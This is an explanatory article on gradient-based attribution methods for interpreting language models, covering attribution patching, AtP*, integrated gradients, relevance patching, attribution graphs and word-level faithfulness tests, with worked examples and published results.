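| Average gradient along the path | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT-style multiplier | (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) × 2 | 1 |

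The last two are exact here, but they are harder to get for a neuron deep inside a model. Dividing the change in the final output by the change in $h$ requires the patched run, which we wanted to avoid. DeepLIFT avoids that run by multiplying ratios from each later operation. However, it takes those ratios from two complete runs, in which every activation differs, whereas a patch changes only one activation and whatever depends on it.

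Nanda compared the plain gradient estimate with real patching on GPT-2 Small. The estimate was accurate for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. This is probably because replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. The model also applies layer normalisation, a nonlinear operation that rescales the stream to a standard size, before passing it to each layer.

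### Two ways to miss an important activation

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank the activations by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects. This exposes activations that only seemed important, but an important activation with a low estimate may never be tested. They found two common causes of such misses.

The first problem is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one position's score is 10 higher than the other's, so its attention weight is 0.99995. A patch to the query lowers the difference by 12, to −2, and the weight drops to 0.12. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a drop of only 0.0005. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key, which gives the correct drop of 0.88. They use the gradient only for the rest of the model.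 Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the layer with the −0.99 gives an estimate of 1.00, which in a 12-layer model raises the average to about 0.10. (The match with the true effect is luck, but the activation is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.)

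Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the activations with the largest effects. In one test, the clean prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the other asked for Beijing's. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of activations, and AtP\* did even better. Both were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to differ from prompt to prompt.

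These tests measure whether the method finds the right activations, not how accurately it estimates the sizes of their effects. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the lower-ranked activations and calculate a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Researchers often want to know which connections between components matter, as well as which components. A circuit is a set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. Edge attribution patching scores every connection with the gradient estimate and keeps the highest-scoring ones. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output.

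*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaced the single gradient with an average over blends of the two prompts. The method blends the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, usually in five steps. If $h$ rises evenly from 0 to 2 as the prompts blend, the five gradients of $\min(h, 1)$ are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. In a real model, though, blending the prompts changes all the activations at once, and not necessarily in a straight line, so even infinitely many steps might not give the effect of a single patch.

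Averaging the gradient over the blended prompts also solves a problem that *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes. A common output measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the patch. Before any patch, this divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the plain method gives every connection a score of zero. The gradient is generally not zero at the blended prompts.

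Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no better than on the corrupted prompt. Circuits from averaged gradients were at least as good as those from plain gradients. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet are"), where the plain method's circuits failed completely until they included 1,000 connections. But on a task like the one with John and Mary, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while those from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

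The averaged scores' advantage over plain gradients was in the top 50 or so connections. Accuracy there matters because a circuit can fail if it lacks a single crucial connection, such as the one from the input to the first MLP. The averaged scores ranked the full set of connections less accurately than plain gradients did. They always correlated better with real patching, at above 0.8, but their errors weren't consistently smaller. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses the same method to locate connections for editing a model's knowledge, and gives saturation as the reason for not using plain gradients.

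### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. For an activation function, it replaces the slope with the output divided by the input, which equals DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier with a reference of zero. For $\min(h, 1)$ at $h = 2$, this coefficient is 0.5, so replacing $h$ with 0 gives a predicted change of −1, which is correct. But if the other prompt's value is 1, replacing $h$ with it gives a predicted change of −0.5, although the output stays the same. Using the plain gradient, which is 0 at $h = 2$, gives the correct prediction of no change.

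Relevance patching also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which deals with one suspected cause of the errors in the residual stream. Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, using eight models. The figures are correlations with real patching, where 1 is perfect agreement up to scale:

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
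|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
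| | Relevance patching | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with the one exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Relevance patching agreed least with real patching in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model isn't enough to tell whether size was the cause, but the weaker agreement is a reason not to assume that the results hold for today's much larger models.

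A second experiment looked at subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and used much less computation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of relevance patching that also treats the attention weights as constants, whereas Jafari and colleagues had no special rule for attention. Holding the weights constant avoids taking gradients through a saturated softmax, but a component that matters only because it changes where a head attends then gets no credit.

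### Attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its score can be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, instead calculates attributions between learned features in an 18-layer language model. It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate them. Each of the transcoder's features is active only occasionally, and the features are easier to interpret than neurons.

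rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, explains how the method then makes the calculation linear. For a given prompt, it freezes the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at the values they had in the original run. With the MLPs replaced too, every direct route from one feature to another consists only of multiplications by fixed numbers and additions. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and the weights along all its direct routes to a later feature add up to 0.4. It contributes 1.2 to the sum that enters the later feature. Another feature with an activation of 2 and a total weight of −0.1 contributes −0.2.

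The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so gradient times activation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Linear rule all give 1.2 and −0.2 with a reference of zero, and saturation can't distort the result. This only holds for one step at a time. Each feature has its own threshold, so removing the first feature might switch the later one off entirely, which would affect everything after it more than we would expect from the 1.2.

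An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows from the input tokens, through the features, to the output. According to *circuit-tracer*, the documentation for an open-source version, the graph also includes "error nodes" for the part of the original computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. That part can be large. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, reports that the largest transcoder's replacement model predicted the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. Researchers can use the software to set a feature to a new value and see how the model's output changes. This tests an arrow more directly than the calculation that produced it.

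A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention head attended to the first word, because the method freezes attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs.

### The Jacobian lens

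In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that a model can report and reason with only a small part of its activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparing deliberately planning where to go shopping with unconsciously adjusting one's posture.

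The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens to find these representations. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes it as measuring each activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each pair of input and output, so the tool almost certainly uses gradients.

If the gradient varies between contexts, averaging changes what it means. For example, if $h$ is below 1 in half of the contexts and above 1 in the rest, the average gradient of $\min(h, 1)$ is 0.5. This fairly summarises what the activation tends to do and avoids a misleading zero from one saturated example, but it is wrong for every individual context, where the gradient is either 0 or 1. The lens therefore seems better for finding out what an activation generally promotes than for explaining one answer.

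### Tests of attributions to words

Language models also pose problems for the older task of attributing an output to its inputs, in this case words. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for attention, which multiplies attention weights by values. AttnLRP, one version for transformers, gives each of the two factors half of the credit. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that the result then depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$:

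| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out sets one input to zero and records the fall in the output, so its result can't depend on how the network arranges the multiplication. The Shapley values, which also use references of zero, are easy to add because the three inputs play identical roles. The same kind of disagreement appeared in small attention networks without a softmax that You and colleagues trained on MNIST.

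They also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version that treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the credit to the values. On BERT, a transformer they trained to classify film reviews, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers. This may be because AttnLRP's softmax rule uses a linear approximation, which can miss the large shift in attention when a word is removed.

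However, AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP in tests that insert or delete words in order of importance, and leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard either. If either "awful" or "terrible" is enough for a negative verdict, leave-one-out gives both words zero in a review that contains both, just as the inputs of network A get zero when covered one at a time. In the multiplication example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 72 for an output of 24.

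Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found an unfair comparison in another kind of test. Instead of deleting words in order, the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how much the model's predictions change. (A companion test removes words with that probability instead.) Suppose two methods score a three-word text as follows:

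| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Words kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Method Y | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

X and Y rank the words identically, but Y's scores are the squares of X's. X keeps more of the text, so the predictions will probably change less and X will look more faithful. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that the methods keep the same number of words on average. Here, taking the square root of Y's scores correctly makes them identical to X's.

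Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral models with 8 and 7 billion parameters respectively, comparing plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and several other methods. No method was consistently best in the test that keeps the important words. In the test that removes them, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did well. Like Grad-CAM, it uses gradients to weight the channels of a layer, and it combines these weights with a measure of attention to each word. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because they designed both the method and the test.

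### What a score for a hidden unit leaves out

Suppose patching has identified an attention head that helps GPT-2 Small answer "Mary". The head's patching score depends on the pair of prompts used. Both prompts are in English, mention the same two people and call for a name next, so any component that only detects these things has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching that component changes almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Nanda regards this as the point of the method, because it isolates one part of the behaviour, but a component with a low score can still matter to the answer.

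A high score shows where information is, but not what the model does with it. In Nanda's example, information about the second clause's subject moves to the last position in layers 7 and 8. The model might detect that this name is a repeat and then move that result, or it might move the name itself and detect the repeat afterwards. Patching the residual stream would give the same results in both cases.

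The head may also do something unrelated in other kinds of text, which experiments on sentences about shops and bags can't reveal.

Finally, other components may compensate for a patch. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when certain main heads stop working, so actually patching a main head can have little effect even though the model normally relies on it. Nanda points out that attribution patching can be more useful here because it is less accurate. Its straight-line estimate doesn't reproduce the compensation correctly, so it is likely to identify the head as important, though it may get the direction of the effect wrong.
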